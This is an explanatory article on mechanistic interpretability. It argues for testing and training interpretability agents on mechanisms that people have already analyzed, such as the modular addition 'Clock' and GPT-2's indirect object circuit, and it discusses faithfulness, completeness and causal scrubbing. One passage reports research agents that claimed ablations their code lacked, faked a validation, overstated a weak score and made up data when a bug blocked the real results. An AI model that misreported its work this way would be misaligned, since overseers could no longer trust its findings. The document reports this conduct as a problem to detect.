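# Hand-analyzed mechanisms as ground truth and training signal for automated interpretability

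## Interpretability agents and the case for problems with known answers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the steps the network follows to do a given task, which are called its mechanism. Researchers have worked out some mechanisms by hand, mostly in small networks and in parts of small language models. Language models began doing this work too in about 2023. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs them on another network and writes an explanation of what it finds.

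It is hard to know whether such an explanation is right. One proposal is to test the agents on mechanisms that people have already worked out, use the results to measure how far an agent's stated confidence can be trusted, and perhaps train agents on these mechanisms as well. Judging the proposal requires some background on what these networks consist of and how experiments on them work.

### Components and circuits

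Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token's position. Layer after layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and two kinds of component write to it. An attention head moves information between positions, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the last word, where the model has to predict what follows. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is there; some factual knowledge seems to sit in these layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as a sum, which in simplified notation is

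h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

where h is the residual stream and Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization. Follow the sum back through the layers, and the stream at any point is the encoded input plus everything that any component has added so far. This is why people can study one component at a time, although the contributions are not independent, since each component works on what the earlier ones wrote.

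GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much of this research uses, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLPs. Each component's output is available to all later components through the residual stream, which makes roughly 32,000 connections by the count in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026). A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one behavior.

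### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The basic experiment is to interfere with a component and watch the model's output. In ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with zero or an average value. If the model then fails at the task, the component mattered. Ablation is imprecise because it can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the Italy prompt and saves each component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the France prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one and letting the rest of the computation proceed as usual. If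 the prediction shifts from "Paris" toward "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for each component. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both ask for a city, so it will not detect the components that make the model answer with a city.

The same operation can check a whole circuit. The researcher runs the France prompt and overwrites every connection outside the proposed circuit with its value from the Italy run. If the model still predicts what it normally predicts, the circuit is faithful: it reproduces the full model's behavior on its own. Khadka turns this into a score,

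f = 1 - KL/KL_cut

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and those of the circuit alone. It measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. KL_cut is the same divergence with every connection cut. A circuit that matches the full model's predictions perfectly therefore scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

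Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2. With every connection cut, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then KL_cut = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), which is about 1.36. A circuit that gives "Paris" 0.7 and "Rome" 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.026, so f is about 0.98. A worse circuit that gives "Paris" 0.4 and "Rome" 0.6 has a divergence of about 0.33. Its f is about 0.75, which is fairly high given that its top answer is wrong.

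That is a toy case, but the problem also occurs in practice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same automated search method. In 13 to 24 percent of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that behaved worse on held-out examples scored better on the KL measure. Faithfulness is useful to measure, but a high score does not show that a circuit is the right one.

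### Finding the parts and saying what they do

Localization is finding which components of a network matter for a behavior, and role explanation is describing what each of them does. Software already does much of the localization but little of the role explanation. A 2023 program called ACDC prunes the connections a behavior does not depend on, and faster methods have followed it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such programs do not describe what the remaining components do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, likewise call role explanation "largely manual and difficult to scale".

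One of their examples is a two-layer transformer that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Localization identifies the MLP in the first layer and one attention head in the second. A role explanation adds that the MLP marks whether each token is an x, and that the head combines these marks into a running fraction. A person needs the role explanation to know how the network computes the fraction.

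Because role explanations have no formula like f, someone has to decide whether an English sentence is true of a component. The usual way is to guess, design an experiment that could prove the guess wrong, and revise.

### From labels to agents

The first attempts to automate role explanation gave the language model a narrow task within an experiment that people had fixed in advance. In the pipeline that Barez and colleagues describe as classical, which largely follows work from 2023, a language model reads texts that strongly activate some unit of the network and proposes a label for it, such as "Python code that handles files". A second model uses the label to predict the unit's activity on new text, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. This evidence is only correlational, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that strongly activating texts often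 suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in the network.

Researchers at MIT then let the language model choose its own tests. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes how their agent might study an artificial neuron. It tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", finds that "car" gets the strongest response, then tries planes and boats to see whether the neuron responds to cars or to transport in general. Later agents intervene inside the network. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) writes down three to five hypotheses about a component, chooses the next experiments, often writing its own prompts for them, looks at the results and repeats the process. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component.

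In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the computer scientist Chenhao Tan observed that an ordinary coding agent would look for a circuit if told to. By late 2025, nobody needed a purpose-built system for this.

### The argument for known answers

No single one of these works makes the whole argument for trying agents on known mechanisms. Its steps come from different people.

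The case starts from the claim that agents now produce more explanations than people can check. According to Tan, by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its daily use of agents, also names human verification as the main bottleneck. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the labor. Experts checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people, and took 2.2 hours on each on average, or 66 hours in total.

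People also have to check the work. More than 90 percent of the 30, human work included, had at least one reproducibility failure. Tan describes agents that reported ablation studies their code didn't contain, and one "validation" that only looked up whether a component was on the list supplied at the start. At Goodfire, agents presented a mediocre score as "meaningful signal" and made up data when a bug blocked the real results. Some of these problems will fade as models improve, as the company expects, but people will still need to check because better agents also write more convincing reports.

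The next difficulty is that ordinary trained models come without a known correct explanation. A software agent can run a test suite to see whether its code passes, but Goodfire notes that research has "no such verifiable reward". Gordon likewise says that researchers have no true labels to compare with descriptions of network components. Haklay and colleagues add that two valid explanations can differ in how abstract they are, so disagreement between agents does not prove that either is wrong. Faithfulness scores do not solve this problem, because they measure how well an explanation locates the relevant components but not whether it describes their roles correctly. Bai, Tan and their colleagues have built an agent that reviews another agent's work, but Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewer.

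So agents have to be tested on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Sharkey and colleagues recommend this for interpretability methods in general and list several ways to obtain such networks. The MIT group built a collection of artificial functions for the purpose. Sarah Schwettmann, one of its leaders, told Gordon that clean benchmarks with known answers had driven much of the progress in language models, and hoped for the same in interpretability. Known answers let researchers check whether an agent is right, but an agent that is right about a small network may be wrong about a much larger one.

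Careful human analyses are one source of known answers. Barez and colleagues come closest to proposing their use for both testing and training interpretability agents. One of their proposed safeguards is to test automated interpretability on mechanisms with known explanations, "e.g., from prior human analysis". The safeguard also includes calibrated confidence and an estimated error rate alongside every automated finding, but it does not cover training the agents.

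Problems with known answers can also come from models built to contain a known mechanism. Engineers can generate a transformer's weights from a human-written program (a compiled model), or train a network to follow a known circuit while keeping its weights close to those of ordinary training (a semi-synthetic model). Khan and colleagues chose semi-synthetic models for their benchmark partly because an agent may simply remember a famous published circuit. The advantage of hand-analyzed mechanisms is that they arose in training without anyone specifying them, like the mechanisms people want to understand.

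### Testing, calibration and training

The simplest use of a known answer is to test the agent. The agent explains the network, and a person or a program compares its explanation with the reference answer, the explanation that counts as correct. The result measures how often the agent is right on similar cases, but it can't be used to tell which individual answers to believe.

That requires calibration, the agreement between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. For example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studies calibration in language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The other model had learned a secret word that it never writes, so every answer was clearly right or wrong. Asking for a confidence from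 0 to 100 was useless, and in one of the four systems the number was higher, on average, for wrong answers. Agreement among twenty sampled answers worked much better, and five words with known answers were enough to tune it. Without known answers, no one could have told which measure was better. A secret word is far easier to get right than a mechanism, though, and each word supplied 300 samples. With 30 independent explanations, each given with 80 percent confidence, chance alone would typically move the share correct by about seven percentage points.

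Training is the most demanding use. Goodfire observes that there is far less training data for running good experiments than for building software. Published circuit analyses add little, because papers tend to report the final explanation and leave out the hypotheses that failed. A known answer could also be used to reward the agent for an explanation that matches it.

Localization may not need known answers as a reward. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small down to circuits, with faithfulness as part of the reward, and held back the published human circuits to check that the program had not merely learned to score well on the reward formula. There is no such formula for explaining the roles of components, so the known answers would have to supply the reward and could then no longer serve as a fair test. Barez and colleagues warn of a related risk, in which automated interpretability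 helps improve the models that later do the interpreting, and scores rise without better understanding.

### Three doubts

There may be too few cases. Khadka refers to circuits analyzed by humans for "a small number of behaviours". Haklay and colleagues assembled six published analyses for their comparison, all of which described both the components' roles and how the components group together. They point out that having so few cases makes it easier for an agent to remember or guess the answers. Each case used for training also leaves one fewer for testing.

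The cases may also be the wrong kind. Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyze, which makes interpretability look easier than it is. An agent that does well on such tasks may do badly on a frontier model. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues however that fully understanding a small model would teach researchers how to understand the next larger one. A commenter on the post doubts that anyone can fully understand a model, given how much of the world's detail it absorbs. Testing agents requires only that people understand single mechanisms well enough to grade against, and that success on those mechanisms predicts success elsewhere, which is an empirical question.

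Circuit analysis has also typically required substantial time and several researchers, according to Haklay and colleagues. The Alignment Forum post reports circuits simple enough to understand fully in a day's work, but they come from models that its author's team trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. This training makes the circuits faster to analyze, but it also makes the models less like those that agents will have to explain.

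## Two mechanisms worked out by hand: modular addition and indirect object identification

Two of the best-known hand analyses show how much work it takes to understand a mechanism well enough to treat it as known. The first covers a tiny transformer that only does modular addition. The second covers indirect object identification, one small skill of GPT-2 small, whose components also do many other things. This second analysis leaves more unexplained.

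### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 70 gives 120 − 113 = 7. The network reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, or logit, and its output is the answer with the highest logit. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons.

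Only 12,769 such sums exist, and the team trained the network on 30 percent of them. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. Around the 10,000th pass through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump grokking, and the team reverse-engineered the network to find its cause.

The network turned out to use trigonometry. Its embedding, the table that gives each input token its starting vector, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

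w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. The two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each increase of a by 1 moves the point k/113 of a full turn. To add two numbers, the network can therefore add two angles. The circle takes care of the "modulo 113", because 113 steps always come to a whole number of turns.

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points with the standard identities

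cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b-c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them in its weights. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results.

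To compute 50 + 70 at frequency 14, the number 50 is placed 14 × 50 = 700 steps around the circle, which is six full turns plus 22 steps and puts it at 70.1 degrees. The number 70 sits at 242.1 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and -0.468 and -0.884 for 70. The identities give a cosine of about 0.67 and a sine of about -0.74 for the sum. The candidate 7 has the same cosine and sine, so its score is 0.67² + 0.74², which is 1 apart from rounding.

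One frequency would not be enough, though. At frequency 14 the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. The other frequencies separate the two:

| Frequency | c = 7 (correct) | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | -0.418 | -0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

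These totals weight all five frequencies equally, whereas the trained network gives them somewhat different weights. With equal weights, the closest wrong answers are 23 and 104, both 16 away from 7.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the first clue to the mechanism in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the embedding and found that only six of 56 possible frequencies had any real strength. The later parts of the network used five of those six. The matrix that maps the MLP's neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of the same five frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55 percent of its size.

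Waves in the weights don't prove that the network adds angles. So the team measured the MLP's activity along each of the ten directions, for all inputs. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14 they found

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) - 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

which is very nearly 44 times the first identity. In every one of the ten directions, a single cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) term explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and there are 1.4 million of those.

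The hardest part to pin down is how the network computes the products that the identities need, such as cos(wa)cos(wb). An attention head can form a product because it multiplies what it copies by its attention weights. Two of the four heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and copy nearly the same thing, so their products cancel and they only strengthen the waves. The products for the remaining three frequencies must then arise in the MLP. There, 433 of the 512 neurons behave much like a quadratic expression in waves of one frequency, which explains over 85 percent of each neuron's variance. The fit is good, but it doesn't show how the neurons produce this behavior. In his own review of the project's first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda concedes that even this model "has some details we didn't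 fully understand".

The ablations are the strongest evidence. When the team deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activity, the network's loss (its average error, where lower is better) rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. When they kept the ten directions and deleted everything else, the loss fell to half its original value. If the explanation had missed something important, this deletion should have raised the loss. Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted quadratics raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

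The team kept one simplification, which was to ignore the path by which information bypasses the MLP. Removing that path nearly quadruples the loss, but the loss is so small to begin with that accuracy doesn't change.

The team explained the late jump by repeating the same ablations on copies of the network saved during training. By about pass 1,400 the network had memorized its training examples. From then until pass 9,400, accuracy on unseen sums barely changed, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training data, showing that the circle mechanism was already growing. The jump came afterwards, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing what the network had memorized.

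The team trained four more networks in the same way, from different random starting weights. All four learned the same algorithm but used different sets of three or four frequencies. Any reference answer for this case has to separate the algorithm from the frequencies, which are specific to each set of weights. Later papers call the algorithm the Clock, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same task.

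The choice of mathematical tool also affects which algorithm an analysis finds. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply modulo a prime and finds that they do so by adding exponents on a circle. This works because every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform based on the exponents, only a few frequencies appear in the network. Earlier analyses used the Fourier transform that suits addition and found waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. An interpretability agent could easily make the same mistake even if all its measurements were correct.

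### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The team generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and lists of names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

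A simple rule that solves the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this rule. They started from the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the heads that directly influence the ones they had just found.

The team couldn't answer that question with ordinary activation patching, because changing one head also changes every head that depends on it. So they developed path patching, in which they take a head's output from a second prompt and send it to one chosen destination, while holding all other heads at their original values. The second prompt uses the same template with three unrelated names, so no name is the obvious answer, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".

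The circuit has seven classes of head. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by way of the previous token heads |
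| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went" instead, because previous token heads have marked it as the word after "John". Researchers already knew induction heads from repeated text, where they help a model that has seen A followed by B to predict B the next time A appears. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate its first occurrence. To check these roles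 outside the task, the team ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the strongest previous-token patterns of all 144 heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction. Head 0.10 did not show the expected pattern.

The model makes its prediction at the last word, "to". An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one, and it copies information from the positions where the two match best. The S-inhibition heads attend from "to" back to the second "John" and copy the signal stored there. This signal changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to either "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output.

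The team tested the signal by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same repeated name but the positions of the first two names swapped, it fell to -0.99, so the model preferred "John". With both the name and position information reversed, it was -3.16. The model tracks both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and the position matters more. The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads, since altering the position in their output had at least 88 percent of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

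Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it put all its attention on a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95 percent of cases, against less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse. The team speculates that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To make sure they had found every name mover, the team knocked out all three at once, expecting the behavior to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent because backup heads took over. The team kept the eight backup heads with the largest effect, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and only four of these closely resemble ordinary name movers. Such redundancy makes single ablations unreliable, since removing an important head can have no visible effect.

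### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, all based on F, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. F(M), the value for the full model, is 3.56. F(C), the value for a circuit C, is measured after replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. This leaves the MLPs intact, so the tests apply only to the attention heads.

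Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) - F(C)|. For the 26-head circuit it is 0.46, which means the circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's logit difference. This measure is narrower than Khadka's score, which compares all possible next words, and it is easy to satisfy. A smaller version of the circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, has a gap of only 0.1. It would be the better circuit by faithfulness alone, even though it lacks heads that clearly affect the output.

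Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads K from both should have the same effect on both. The incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) - F(M \ K)|

where C \ K means the circuit without the heads in K. It should be small for every possible K. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms running in parallel and a researcher finds just one of them. The circuit is faithful, but removing the mechanism it contains destroys the circuit while the full model carries on.

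With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to try. The circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads, where the 13-head version did badly. The team then searched for the worst case, adding heads to K one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The mismatch reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference, and on this search the 26-head circuit did no better than the 13-head one. The sets that produced large mismatches mixed heads from several classes (one was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and the team could not say what the circuit lacked. The best-known circuit in a language model therefore fails one of the tests in its own paper, and stricter standards of proof have appeared since.

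Minimality asks whether every head v in the circuit earns its place. The researcher has to find some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) - F(C \ K)|

is large, meaning that removing v on top of K makes a difference. Without any S-inhibition heads, for instance, the circuit scores 0.24, and with 8.10 alone restored it scores 1.01. Every head passed, in the sense of changing the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, and some backup heads barely clear it. The formula also ignores direction. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts in its favor.

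The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies "John" by repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The team acknowledges that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the prediction could have failed, and they tested it on sentences outside the set they had analyzed.

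### What a usable case record contains

A person can learn a good deal from either paper, but testing or training an agent also requires a program that can rerun the experiments and check the agent's answers against the results. The table shows what a record of the indirect object case would need to contain and how much of that the original paper supplies.

| Field | Entry for indirect object identification | In the paper? |
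|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, with the exact weights | Model named, code public |
| Prompts | 15 templates in two name orders, word lists, measure of success | Yes |
| Contrast prompts | Same templates with three unrelated names | Yes |
| Components | 26 heads, each with its token position | Yes |
| Roles | Seven classes, with the evidence for each head | Uneven, weakest for the backup heads |
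| Experiments | Patching, knockouts and copying tests, with results for each prompt | Mostly averages |
| Failed hypotheses | An early knockout method that hid two classes of head | Only a hint |
| Known gaps | MLPs, attention of the S-inhibition heads, sets that fail completeness | Yes |

Even the first two fields need care. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7 percent of these prompts right, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3 percent. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other word. Averages can also mislead. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested the model on all nine million sentences that fit one of the two name orders and found that it fails for some names, including Lisa. An agent that tested the circuit on Lisa could correctly report that the circuit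 doesn't work. The published explanation also covers only a narrow set of sentence formats, as *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) points out.

The contrast prompts determine what an experiment can detect. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues used contrast prompts with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. Khadka also studied this task, but swapped a name so that the other person became the right answer, which leaves a repeated name in the prompt. Two agents using different contrasts could therefore patch the same head, get different results and both be right.

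The list of components also varies between versions of the same case. The preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 26 heads, while the abstract of the conference version counts 28. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent 18 heads in six groups, which is the number left after dropping the eight backup heads from the preprint's 26. An agent's score means little unless the record states which list it was scored against. This agent also received its list at the start, along with 20 prompts, so a benchmark has to separate what the agent is given from what it must find.

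Some of this already exists in a form that programs can read. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, saves a report on each circuit, filed by task, model and search algorithm. Its example for indirect object identification lists a circuit of 46 components that scores 0.97 on a patching test and 0.33 on an ablation test, so a record has to name the test behind each number. The example has no entry for what any component does. Bai and colleagues store a list of pass-or-fail checks with a reason for each. In one of their examples, an indirect object experiment was written up as strongly supporting its hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was -4.2 percent of the baseline. A record could use the same format for its role explanations and mark which ones an experiment has tested. Wang and colleagues would have to leave some checks blank, since they skipped further checks on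 the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

They deserve credit for disclosing that, since many papers don't. According to Barez and colleagues, interpretability papers may omit negative results, failures and any figure for how much of a behavior the explanation covers. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, argues that authors should also disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) asks for results across several prompt templates, datasets and random seeds. The modular addition paper comes close to this by providing extra seeds, public code and downloadable copies of the network, but few networks take so little compute to retrain.

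Failed hypotheses are the hardest field to fill from published papers. For the indirect object circuit, a companion post by the same team, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, describes one. The team first knocked out heads by replacing their output with its average over ordinary prompts for the task. Knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads this way had little effect, which wrongly suggested that these heads didn't matter. Because every ordinary prompt repeats a name, the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and that was enough to keep the rest of the circuit working. The published paper only briefly explains why the team averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead. An agent trained on the paper alone would learn to use those prompts without seeing the result that revealed the problem with ordinary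 ones.

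## How completely a mechanistic explanation can be verified

Scoring an agent against a human explanation assumes that the human explanation is right. Researchers can check an explanation in several ways, ordered here roughly from weakest to strongest: removing a component, patching along single paths, resampling everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, replacing trained weights with hand-written ones, and calculating the network's accuracy from its weights. So far, the strongest check has worked only on very small networks.

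### Removing and patching components

Ablation can show that a component matters but not what it does. It can also miss an important component if another takes over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that zeroing or averaging a component's output tests the wrong claim. The claim to test is usually that the output carries no information relevant to the task, rather than that the component does nothing. To test it, a researcher can replace the output with the component's output on a randomly chosen input. The replacement has all the usual properties of the component's output but no connection to the current input.

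Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit with path patching, which tests one path at a time, so it can't show whether the paths they found are together enough to produce the behavior.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whole circuits at once. They kept a circuit's connections, replaced the values on all the others with zeros or with values from an altered prompt, and ran statistical tests on the result. Two of their six circuits come from compiled models, where the true circuit is known. The other four come from trained networks. One continues repeated text (induction), and one fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions (docstrings). The last two, both from GPT-2 small, perform indirect object identification and "greater-than", the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1973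 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

The team applied three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the inputs. The test allows 40 to 60 percent.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than 90 percent of irrelevant ones. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

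| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit wins) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but its appendix lists it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones.

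The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit or the model outperforms the other, but not by how much. A circuit that does slightly worse than the model on every input fails completely. The independence test can be too lenient because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

The team also ran looser tests against random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary. However, the team could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. On both tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit.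 This happened when the team patched in values from altered prompts but not when they used zeros, so knockout damage alone is a poor measure of a circuit.

Like faithfulness scores, all of these tests concern which connections belong to the circuit, not what its components do.

### Resampling everything the explanation calls irrelevant

Causal scrubbing also tests the role that an explanation gives each part of the network. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and states which part carries out each step. An algorithm then swaps activations in every way the explanation permits and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

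In Redwood Research's example, a network reads three numbers and predicts whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results, while component C and the third number don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's output on one should work equally well on the other. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm can also randomize the second and third numbers when computing A. It works backwards from the output and makes all of these swaps together.

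The team tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, which they had already explained by other methods. They scored explanations on a scale where 100 percent means the network's loss is unchanged and 0 percent means it equals the loss with shuffled labels. Their account of three attention heads scored 88 percent when they added details of how two of the heads get their information, 84 percent with details of the third head instead, and 72 percent with both. The standard account of induction heads in a two-layer language model scored only 35 percent. This rose to 86 percent after they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some further paths.

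More specific explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. An explanation with no claims allows no swaps and scores 100 percent, so a score means little unless the reader knows how specific the explanation is.

Some false explanations also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the behavior, such as the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the score most, which would expose such omissions.

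Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later wrote that the method's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He describes its results on the indirect object circuit as "mediocre" and thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition had "held up quite well" under a similar test. This matches the difference between the two cases in the original papers.

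### Hand-written weights and proofs

A more demanding check is to write out the computation a component is supposed to perform and replace the component with it. Nanda and colleagues did this by replacing 433 neurons of the modular addition network with fitted formulas. If the network still works, the formulas capture what those neurons contribute to its performance, at least on the inputs tested. Writing a whole new network by hand is weaker evidence, because the trained network may solve the same task differently.

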